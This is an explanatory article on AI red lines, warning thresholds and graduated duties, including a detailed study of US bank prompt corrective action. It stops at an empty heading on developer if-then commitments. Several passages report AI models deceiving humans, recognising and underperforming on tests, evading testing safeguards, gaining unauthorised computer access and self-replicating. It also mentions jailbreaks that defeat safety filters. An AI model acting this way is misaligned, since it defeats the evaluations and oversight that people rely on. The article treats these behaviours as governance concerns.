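# Graduated Obligations Below AI Red Lines: What Should Follow When a Warning Threshold Is Crossed

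## Red lines, warning thresholds and the duties that can attach below a line

An AI red line prohibits AI systems from doing something, or developers and states from building something, however useful the result and however good the safeguards. Graduated obligations are duties that begin earlier, while a system is still permitted but is approaching the line. They range in severity from telling an authority what a test has found to stopping development of the system. Regulators in other fields have long worked this way. US bank supervisors, for example, have had a fixed series of increasingly strict measures for weakening banks since the early 1990s. AI developers have written comparable steps into their own policies, and a few legislatures have put some into statute, but no international agreement with a schedule of such duties is in force.

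### What a red line forbids

Much of the current use of the term goes back to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter that two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched around the time of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, more than 300 prominent figures by mid-2026, asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of that year. The letter doesn't list specific red lines, but the organisers give examples in an accompanying Q&A, taking care not to endorse any particular wording. One would bar states from delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, another would bar the deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, and a third would bar systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.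 The nuclear example restricts what people do with a system, whereas the self-replication example restricts the system itself, so a developer could breach it without anyone intending harm.

The deadline is about to expire with no such agreement in sight. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a conference on autonomous weapons, also among the organisers' examples, that ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no commitment to binding rules.

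Even an agreed prohibition could be enforced only after someone discovered a breach, and if the breach were a system copying itself onto outside computers, the copies would already exist by then. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and prison sentences may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. It proposes that developers show with high confidence, before deployment, that their systems will stay behind the line, much as a nuclear operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting a reactor.

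The same post concedes that developers of today's large language models probably cannot supply that proof, because the models' internal workings are opaque and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safety filters. Strictly enforcing the demand for proof would therefore keep most advanced models off the market, while enforcing it loosely would again mean punishing breaches after they happen. Duties below the line avoid both problems by requiring a developer to do more as the evidence becomes more worrying, without waiting for either proof of safety or a proven breach.

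### The warning threshold

A warning threshold is a measurable point below a red line at which extra duties begin. The distance between the two is the margin, and how large it should be depends on how fast systems improve and how long the duties take to carry out. Many writers use "red line" and "capability threshold" almost interchangeably, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line in terms of model capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", whereas a capability threshold takes the adequacy of the mitigations into account. A developer can therefore lawfully pass a warning threshold as long as it then carries out the duties that apply, but it cannot lawfully cross a red line, whatever safeguards it has in place.

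For biological weapons, a red line might forbid any system that gives an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance with a real weapons process. The warning threshold would sit lower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the threshold that the Forum's members, the large AI developers, had converged on by then. A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources open to them. Suppose a developer finds that novices who use its model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol much better than novices who use a search engine. The novices still lack a laboratory and the dangerous materials needed for a weapon, so the Forum treats the threshold mainly as a prompt for further risk assessment or stronger safeguards. Several developers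 use a series of such levels, and groups of scientists have proposed similar early-warning thresholds.

The margin below a red line depends on how the line is worded. If the prohibition covers every system that "facilitates" weapons development, as in the example from the *Global Call*, it arguably also covers the case of the novice with the better protocol, which leaves no margin. The post on the OECD's site suggests setting two boundaries, one below which behaviour is definitely acceptable and one above which it is definitely unacceptable, and narrowing the grey area between them case by case. A warning threshold belongs at or near the lower boundary.

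### Six duties

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Most agreed that a company should disclose the breach of a threshold publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else a developer should have to do. The candidate duties can be reduced to six.

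Notification requires a developer (or, under a treaty, a state) to tell a named recipient that a system has reached a threshold, usually within a fixed time. Unlike routine reports, which are due on a schedule and cover whatever happened in that period, a notification is due because the threshold has been reached. It is the least burdensome duty for the developer, since work continues. The developer cannot take the information back, but sending it does not limit what the developer can do next.

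Enhanced testing means more tests, or more frequent ones, than the developer ran before the threshold was crossed. The baseline is regular testing, such as the evaluations that Google DeepMind's 2024 policy provided for at every sixfold increase in effective computing power. The extra tests take staff time and money, and they can delay a release if the results have to come first. The duty is easy to lift because the developer returns to its ordinary testing schedule.

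In an independent review, someone the developer does not control examines the developer's tests, safeguards or risk assessment. A developer's own testing is not independent just because a contractor takes part. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) cites OpenAI's published assessment of its o1 model, in which OpenAI disclosed that an outside evaluator had not had enough time to conduct its tests. The developer has to give reviewers access to its model and files, and someone has to find and pay qualified reviewers. Their access can end when the review does, but they keep what they learned about the system.

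A hold stops the release or wider use of one model until a stated condition is met. Training and use inside the company can continue. The developer loses revenue, and the hold also affects customers who were waiting for the model or already relied on it. A single decision can lift a hold within a day. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a hold can't stop people from using their copies.

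A pause goes further than a hold and stops training or other development. Behrens and Özcan illustrate the difference with the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. At one level of chemical and biological capability, the company would halt deployment but continue development, and at the next it would halt both. They also point to a weakness of the hold, that thieves can still steal an unreleased model. A pause may cover one model or a whole class, as in the demand reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A pause puts the heaviest burden on the developer, whose chips and staff sit idle and whose rivals may catch up. A company or regulator can decide to end a pause on one model, but ending one on a whole class could require many parties to agree that the danger has passed.

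Consultation requires a state that plans or discovers something risky to discuss it with other states before going further. It demands more than notice, which is complete when the message arrives, because the state must also give the others a chance to respond and hear them out. The burden is diplomatic, but the developer also faces delay if the agreement includes a standstill, a duty not to proceed during the talks. Once the talks end, the state may go ahead unless the agreement gives the others a veto.

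Governments have come closest to proposing this last duty for AI in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. It calls on UN members to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the 22 leaders who endorsed it did not include those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, who include companies, promised better early warning and notification of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas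 para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It also reports that developers undertook to accept independent evaluation and to establish means of interrupting a model's operation.

### What a threshold can measure

Ideally, a threshold would measure risk directly, as the probability and severity of a harm. Nuclear regulation comes close to this. Behrens and Özcan report that US operators must show that the frequency of reactor core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. AI has no equivalent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of risk thresholds. Regulators and developers use four substitutes instead.

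Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to count. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), established methods exist for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before the model exists, and outsiders who monitor computing facilities may be able to verify it. But the link between compute and danger is weak and getting weaker. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, and developers now spend a growing share of their compute on running models after training, which training compute does not include. The report concludes that compute works best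 as a simple first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look. Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement among their experts that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tying a pause to compute rather than directly to tests of dangerous capabilities, because those tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. It would use capability tests to adjust the compute figure over time, but acknowledges that this would keep the figure up to date only if regulators can revise it quickly.

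The Frontier Model Forum calls tested capability a better proxy for risk than compute, but developers' capability thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful uplift" is not quantified well enough for consistent enforcement. Results also depend on the baseline. If each new model is compared with the tools already available, it may look like a small step even while the absolute level of help rises. Some developers avoid this by comparing against the resources of a fixed year, but that baseline slowly goes out of date.

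A threshold can also rest on observed behaviour in testing or in use. The leaders behind the September call pointed to systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world computers. Detecting such an event requires someone watching and a definition that observers can apply, but no inference from a test score. Self-replication is fairly easy to identify because copying is a distinct act, but "power-seeking" is much harder because a system that gathers extra computing resources may only be doing its assigned task efficiently.

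Incidents, meaning harm or near-harm outside the laboratory, are the hardest evidence to dismiss and generally the last to arrive. The evidence is also incomplete and uneven. Jackson and colleagues describe reporting biases, records that omit which tools or capabilities were involved, and the difficulty of deciding how much of an attack to attribute to the AI rather than to the people using it. An incident threshold is a sensible backstop, but a schedule that relied on it alone would take effect as late as a bare prohibition.

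### Why a test can understate what a model can do

Passing a capability test shows that a model has the capability, but failure may be due to the test set-up. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* gives an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, a team of AI agents scored 4.3 times as well as single-agent arrangements. A developer who had tested only a single agent would have greatly underestimated the system's capability, and users could later have obtained the higher capability by building the team, without any new training.

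A model may also hold back when it recognises that it is being tested. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that tests had shown advanced models able to deceive humans and to understand when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Results can also understate a model's abilities for more ordinary reasons. Testers run out of time, or the test is so easy that two very different models both score near the maximum. And a company that will face costly duties above a threshold has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

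Tests can also overstate what a model can do, since a model that answers expert questions about pathogens may still be little help in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using several evaluations and other evidence together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. For a red line, though, understating a model's capability is the more dangerous error, and it is the main reason to set the warning threshold some way below the line.

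### Five questions for any schedule

Arrangements as different as a banking statute, a fisheries treaty and an AI company's safety policy become comparable through their answers to five questions.

1. What is measured? It may be compute, a test result, a behaviour, an incident or, outside AI, something like a bank's capital.
2. Who measures it? Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, public authorities define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that they stay within it. AI companies have largely done both jobs themselves.
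3. What duty follows? A schedule that says only "appropriate measures" leaves this open until the day it matters.
4. Who declares the threshold crossed? With an automatic trigger the measured fact is enough to bring the duty into force. With a discretionary trigger a named person or body must decide that it applies, and may decide not to.
5. How does the duty end? It might lapse on a date, on proof that a condition has been met, or on someone's decision. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a halt to development at the "critical" level could end only when safeguards had brought the model's rating down to "high", and the rating was OpenAI's own.

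## Prompt corrective action: how US banking law escalates as capital falls

Under US rules called prompt corrective action, each step taken as a bank weakens is tied to its capital, and the last step is closure. Banks report the relevant capital ratios every quarter, and many of the duties that follow are automatic. More than 300 banks failed during the severe crisis between 2007 and 2010, and government auditors then examined how supervisors had applied the rules and what the failures cost.

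### Capital and capital ratios

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. A bank that has $1,000 million in loans and other assets and owes $940 million to depositors and other lenders has $60 million in capital, which belongs to its shareholders. If borrowers default on $20 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors can still be repaid in full. If losses exceed $60 million, the bank cannot repay everyone. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, then covers deposits, generally up to $250,000 per depositor, from a fund that banks pay into.

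Capital ratios make banks of different sizes comparable. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so this bank's ratio is 6 percent. Risk-based ratios weight each asset by its riskiness, so a government bond counts for far less than a loan to a property developer. The ratios also differ in which kinds of capital they include. Common equity tier 1, the strictest version, consists mostly of money invested by shareholders and profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares. Total capital adds weaker forms of capital, such as subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid after other creditors if the bank fails.

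A thin cushion also leaves the owners with little to lose, which makes risky loans attractive to them. They keep the profit if a loan works out, while the insurance fund takes most of the loss if it doesn't.

### Forbearance and the act of 1991

Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions (lenders that specialised in home mortgages) closed or received financial assistance. This cost $197.6 billion, according to the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011). Supervisors had the power to intervene earlier in many of these cases, but they often chose forbearance, working with managers for long periods in the hope that the banks would outgrow their problems. Examiners from the period recalled that as long as a bank was profitable, it was hard to persuade its managers, or even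 the examiners' own superiors, that trouble lay ahead.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet their capital requirements in 1988. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of those cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors had used the strongest measures available.

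It is less clear how much money forbearance wasted. Estimates at the time put the added cost of delay at tens of billions of dollars for the savings and loans alone. But a speaker at an FDIC symposium, whose remarks appear in *History of the Eighties*, argued that supervisors had mostly restrained troubled banks earlier than the 1991 rule would have required, and that closing the weakest banks early would have saved the FDIC little relative to its total costs.

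In 1988, the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed a scheme called structured early intervention and resolution, which would give bank supervisors less discretion. It sorted banks into bands by capital. Supervisors could impose restrictions on banks in the higher bands and had to impose them in the lower ones. They would close a bank while it still had some capital, so that losses would fall on shareholders before reaching the insurance fund. Benston and Kaufman later noted that by the time Congress acted, more than 2,000 institutions had failed in the 1980s, many at a high cost.

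The Treasury recommended a similar system of capital "zones" in February 1991. GAO wanted supervisors to act earlier, because by the time capital fell below the minimum it was often too late to do much. It proposed a series of "tripwires", the first of which would apply to unsafe practices in banks that still looked healthy. Supervisors objected that nobody could quantify how well a bank was managed, and that they needed discretion to judge each bank individually. GAO replied that tripwires would reduce their discretion without eliminating it.

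Congress adopted both ideas, but only the capital rule kept its force. When President Bush signed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991, the bank insurance fund had a deficit of roughly $7 billion, its first deficit since the 1930s, according to the Cleveland Fed's *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions* (1992). The act added two sections to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Section 38 contains the capital-based steps. Section 39 called for standards on other matters, including numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards, and supervisors issued broad guidelines instead.

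### The five categories

Section 38, titled *Prompt corrective action* in the U.S. Code, is meant to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the insurance fund. It sorts banks into five categories and lets supervisors set most of the numerical thresholds. The ratios below, current as of June 2026, come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

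| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
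| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet all four minimums to stay in either of the top two categories. A bank with strong risk-based ratios but a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is therefore undercapitalized. The largest banks face an additional leverage test, and some small ones may use a single simplified ratio to show that they are well capitalized. A bank under an order to maintain a specific level of capital cannot count as well capitalized, however high its ratios.

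The lowest category is measured by tangible equity, which is close to tier 1 capital. Congress did constrain the threshold for this category, which must be at least 2 percent of assets and, above that floor, no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio (2.6 percent at today's 4 percent minimum). The OCC set it at 2 percent, the lowest the statute permits. On the leverage measure, about two percentage points of assets therefore separate the first serious restrictions from the point of closure.

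### What each category brings

No bank may pay a dividend, buy back shares or pay a management fee to whoever controls it if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. Supervisors may permit a buyback in narrow circumstances, for example when the bank issues at least as much new stock. A well capitalized bank faces no other restriction under the scheme. An adequately capitalized bank also needs a waiver from the FDIC to take brokered deposits, which are large sums that intermediaries move to whichever bank pays most. The waiver requirement comes from a neighbouring section of the act.

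Once a bank is undercapitalized, several duties begin by operation of law:

- It must stop paying dividends and management fees.
- It must submit a capital restoration plan, generally within 45 days.
- It may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next unless the supervisor has accepted the plan, the growth is consistent with it, and the bank's capital ratio is rising fast enough.
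- It needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

The supervisor must monitor the bank closely and generally decide on its plan within 60 days. It may accept only a plan that rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and doesn't appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The company's liability is limited to 5 percent of the bank's assets or the amount needed to bring the bank back to the required ratios, whichever is less. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized on average in each of four consecutive quarters. The supervisor may also impose any of the measures listed for the next category if it considers this necessary.

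The supervisor must take at least one of the following measures when a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or when an undercapitalized bank fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan to restore its capital. The supervisor can order the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink, or stop activities that carry excessive risk. It can also restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest it pays on deposits. It can order a new election of directors, or the dismissal of directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. It can also force the sale of subsidiaries, or require any other action that would better serve the law's purpose.

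The law limits the supervisor's choice. The supervisor must order a share sale or a merger, restrict dealings with affiliates and cap deposit rates, unless it determines in writing, with reasons, that these steps would not serve the purpose of the section. The law also automatically bars the bank from giving senior executives a bonus, or a raise above their earlier average pay, without written approval.

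A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's written permission for any major transaction outside its ordinary business, highly leveraged lending, and changes to its accounting methods, among other things. After 60 days it must normally stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt. Within 90 days its supervisor must appoint a receiver, which takes over the bank and winds it up, or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator, which runs it temporarily.

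The supervisor can do something other than close the bank only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why the alternative would work better. That decision expires after at most 90 days, and the supervisor must then close the bank or make a new decision, again with the FDIC's agreement. A stricter test applies if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it entered that category. It can then stay open only if it has positive net worth, has substantially complied with its plan, is profitable or on a sustainable upward trend, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. If the bank fails and causes the deposit insurance fund a material loss, an inspector general must report on how the supervisor handled it.

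### When a bank has notice

The duties start when a bank has notice of its category, and the OCC's rule leaves little room for dispute over the date. A bank has notice when its quarterly financial report, the Call Report, is due, when it receives a final examination report, or when the OCC informs it of its category in writing. The most recent of these dates governs. Because notice depends on the Call Report's due date, a bank cannot delay its duties by filing late. A rule for AI developers could likewise start the duties on the date test results are due.

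If a material event between reports would put the bank in a lower category, the bank must notify the OCC in writing within 15 calendar days, and the OCC then decides whether to change the category.

The mandatory restrictions bind without an order from the supervisor, though the inspectors general found that supervisors routinely sent letters explaining them. Discretionary measures require a formal directive or an order under another power. Section 38 therefore imposes the first duties automatically but leaves many of the possible further measures to the supervisor's judgement.

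### Moving a bank down on other grounds

A supervisor can also treat a bank as one category lower than its capital implies. To do so, it must find that the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or that the bank has failed to correct a less-than-satisfactory examination rating for its assets, management, earnings or liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand). A well capitalized bank then becomes adequately capitalized. An adequately capitalized bank can face restrictions meant for undercapitalized banks, although it need not submit a capital restoration plan for that reason alone. An undercapitalized bank can face the measures for significantly undercapitalized banks. A supervisor cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category, where the 90-day deadline applies.

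The procedure takes time. Under the FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022), a bank normally has at least 14 days to respond to the notice and can request a hearing, which should begin within 30 days of the request. The hearing officer then has 20 days to make a recommendation, and the final decision must come within 60 days after the record closes. Supervisors rarely use this power. Between January 2006 and March 2010, only the OCC did, and only twice. Supervisors generally preferred ordinary enforcement orders, which can be quicker if the bank consents.

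### An invented bank's slide

Suppose that a national bank, Millbrook, has $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in tier 1 capital at the end of 2026. Its leverage ratio is 6 percent and it is well capitalized. For simplicity, this example assumes that the leverage ratio determines Millbrook's category at every step except the last, and that the bank has no preferred shares, so its tangible equity equals its tier 1 capital.

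In early 2027 several property developers stop repaying their loans. Millbrook writes off $15 million, and its report for 31 March shows capital of $45 million, or 4.5 percent. When that report falls due on 30 April, the bank drops to the "adequately capitalized" category. It can no longer take brokered deposits without a waiver. It may still lend as it likes, and it may pay a dividend if it stays above every minimum afterwards.

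The bank then loses another $9 million. Its report for 30 June, due on 30 July, shows capital of $36 million and a ratio of 3.6 percent, so the bank is undercapitalized from 30 July. It must stop paying dividends and stop growing, and it must submit a restoration plan by 13 September.

On 20 August the bank's largest borrower collapses, costing Millbrook another $10 million and lowering the ratio to 2.6 percent. The bank has until 4 September to report the event. On 10 September the OCC informs it in writing that it is significantly undercapitalized. Executive bonuses now need approval. The OCC must also act, and it follows the statute's presumption by ordering Millbrook to sell new shares, restricting its dealings with affiliates and capping its deposit rates. Millbrook submits its plan on 13 September, and the OCC has until 12 November to answer.

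No investor wants the shares. Examiners find that the bank has been too optimistic about its remaining property loans and make it write off $8 million more. The bank has now shrunk to $980 million in assets and has $18 million in capital, a ratio of just over 1.8 percent. Millbrook becomes critically undercapitalized when the OCC delivers its final examination report on 15 October. Payments on its subordinated debt must stop on 14 December, and the OCC must appoint a receiver by 13 January 2028. If a serious buyer appeared in early January, the OCC could, with the FDIC's written agreement, let the talks continue into April.

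Nobody turns up, and the bank closes on 13 January. Its books still show $18 million more in assets than in debts, but the insurance fund could lose money. Suppose Millbrook owes $940 million to depositors and $22 million to holders of subordinated debt, and its assets are worth 36 percent less than the books show, which was the median discount for 190 banks that failed in the years after 2007. The assets are then worth about $627 million. If insurance covered every deposit, the fund would lose about $313 million, nearly a third of the assets' book value.

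### The record

For about fifteen years, the rule was seldom needed. Benston and Kaufman reported that by the end of 1995 almost no banks were undercapitalized and commercial bank profits were at record levels. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004. A strong economy could account for most of that, but supervision also changed. *Evidence of Improved Monitoring and Insolvency Resolution after FDICIA*, which used the results of individual bank examinations from 1984 to 2003, found substantial changes after the 1991 act in how often banks' ratings moved and in how supervisors dealt with insolvent banks.

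The financial crisis was the first hard test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked every bank whose capital fell below the minimum between January 2006 and September 2010, except 13 that had received special assistance. Of these 569 banks, 270 failed, and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks when the period ended. Another 46 had dissolved, many through mergers, at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only the remaining 30 were open and in reasonable health.

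All 270 banks that failed after falling below the capital minimum cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the minimum, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

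That comparison can't show whether the rule works. Twenty-five banks are a small group, and these were unusual, generally larger and probably better capitalized but with fewer assets they could sell quickly. The comparison also leaves out banks that never failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold capital well above the thresholds to stay clear of them. If so, some of the rule's benefit lies in those banks, and no one has measured how large it is.

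The inspectors general of the three agencies judged supervisors' compliance with the rule more favourably. They reviewed samples of troubled banks and the reports that section 38 requires after costly failures. Of 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, supervisors closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Supervisors said the deadline gave them a clear limit that bank managers and state officials understood. GAO heard that the deadline had helped state supervisors who were under heavy pressure to keep banks open. It also heard that the advance warning gave potential buyers time to examine a bank, which led to higher bids.

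The banks also closed in better condition, at least on their books. One quarter before failure, the median bank in this crisis had equity equal to 1.76 percent of its assets. For banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, the figure was minus 1.03 percent, so the typical one was already insolvent on its books. The rule was a response to regulators leaving insolvent banks open in the hope that they would recover, and on this evidence it largely ended that practice.

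Losses did not fall, however. The inspectors general compared the cost of failures with the assets of the failed banks in the two periods:

| Failed institutions | Loss rate, 1980–1994 | Loss rate, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.61% | 25.02% |
| Banks | 11.42% | 25.05% |
| Savings institutions | 25.40% | 24.94% |

The second period's figure for savings institutions omits Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, which cost the fund nothing because the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase. Including it would have lowered the rate. The later figures were also early estimates, and FDIC officials warned that the true losses would emerge only over five to ten years. Above all, the decline of the 1980s was long and gradual, whereas property values fell abruptly in 2008, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the crash. The comparison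 does show that prompt closure was not enough to keep losses low, which many economists had expected it to do when Congress passed the act.

The rule also has drawbacks. Some of those GAO consulted thought the prospect of closure scares off investors who might have rescued a bank, since they could lose everything within months. An industry group complained that the rule makes banks hold on to their capital in a downturn, when it should be available to absorb losses. Others said that large banks were more likely than small ones to receive aid or extra time.

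### Why capital falls late

The main criticism of the rule is that capital falls only after a bank has been in trouble for some time. A bad loan reduces capital when the bank recognises the loss, which banks tend to do slowly, often only after examiners insist. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst examination rating had to make material corrections to their Call Reports, which usually lowered their reported capital. Like an incident threshold for AI, a capital ratio thus reacts to damage already done.

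The timing of bank failures supports the critics. In 120 failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed, examiners had given the bank one of the two worst overall ratings a median of 275 days before it failed, but the bank became undercapitalized a median of only 107 days before. Of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010, nearly all had far more capital a year before failing than a bank needs to count as well capitalized.

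Unlike Millbrook, most failed banks did not pass through the categories one by one. Of the 108 failed banks for which the inspectors general had data, 22 triggered all three undercapitalized categories, 41 triggered two and 45 triggered one. Twenty banks dropped from the top two categories straight into the critical one, and so skipped the restoration plan and the list of corrective measures as separate steps. The schedule's intermediate steps depend on capital falling gradually. Relying on gradual change would also be risky for AI if capabilities jump from one model to the next, since a developer could reach the last threshold before it had carried out the duties attached to the first.

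Better warnings than the capital rule were available. GAO built a statistical model from financial ratios that researchers had identified in the 1990s. At the start of 2007, loans in default or close to it made up 1.29 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, and 0.64 percent at comparable healthy banks. A year later the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. As of early 2008, the model gave healthy banks about a 3 percent chance of failing within a year, and gave banks that went on to fail without ever triggering the capital rule about a 20 percent chance. GAO built the model after the outcome of the crisis was known, which makes any predictor look better, but the model's main inputs came from research on earlier failures.

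Supervisors had many of these warnings and often did little with them. GAO reviewed 252 bank failures and found that supervisors had put 82.5 percent of the banks on a watch list within the two years before they failed, typically about 21 months before. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures. In 2008, supervisors could still practice forbearance, and did, until a bank's capital fell below the thresholds and the law left them very little choice.

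Defenders of the rule reply that it was meant to limit losses, not to predict failure. The purpose clause of section 38 supports them, and supervisors described the rule to GAO as a backstop in case other measures were delayed. It partly works as one, because it keeps a failing bank from paying out its remaining capital as dividends or taking risks with insured deposits in the hope of recovering. It also sets a date by which regulators must close the bank or give a signed reason for not doing so.

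But the reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. The Senate report on the 1991 act expected supervisors to act at the "first sign of trouble", which is more than a backstop does. Limiting losses also depends on timing. Closing a bank at 2 percent of book capital protects the fund only if the books are nearly right, and in this crisis the typical failed bank's assets were worth about a third less than the books showed. A lagging indicator therefore undermines the purpose its defenders claim for it. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the rule made closure faster and more certain, without clearly showing that it made closure cheaper.

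Moving the trigger earlier would cause more false alarms, as the inspectors general's figures show. Of the 489 banks that fell below the capital minimum by March 2010, 60 percent had failed by the end of that year. Another 679 banks had been on the FDIC's problem list without ever falling below the minimum, and only 25 of those, or about 4 percent, failed. If being on the problem list had triggered mandatory restrictions, most of the additional banks restricted would have been ones that survived. Some may have survived because supervisors intervened, so the true rate of false alarms is unknown, but it would still have been far higher than under the capital trigger.

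GAO nonetheless recommended that supervisors consider further triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists in its survey wanted the rule changed. The most popular options were adjusting each bank's thresholds for its risks, raising all the thresholds, and adding another trigger, such as loan quality. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) argues for a measure based on nonperforming assets (mainly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying) that depositors could also use to judge their bank. The FDIC was wary of triggers other than capital and warned of unintended consequences. Supervisors also feared that banks would quickly find ways around any new numerical limit.

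Some thresholds have risen since the crisis. A well capitalized bank needed tier 1 capital of 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets before the crisis and needs 8 percent today, and regulators have added a common equity measure. The leverage thresholds and the 2 percent line for critical undercapitalization have not changed, and every ratio in the OCC's table is still a measure of capital.

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized under these stricter thresholds when it failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules allowed it to carry most of them at cost, so the losses barely reduced its regulatory capital. After it sold some of the bonds at a loss and announced that it needed new capital, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The FDIC at first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance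 fund about $20 billion. Section 38's restrictions on undercapitalized banks had never applied to the bank. Supervisors could have reclassified it on grounds other than capital, but only by one step, to adequately capitalized. The main additional limits at that level concern brokered deposits and the interest a bank may offer. Even if the capital ratio had counted every loss on the bonds, supervisors would have received it only once a quarter, while the decisive withdrawals took a day.

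## How AI developers tie safeguards to capability levels

AI developers decide for themselves where their capability thresholds lie and when the duties attached to them begin, whereas a US bank has no say in either for its capital thresholds. The developers set these terms in published policies that tie protections to what their models can do. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic's rewrite withdrew the promise that had given its thresholds most of their force.

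### The if-then commitment

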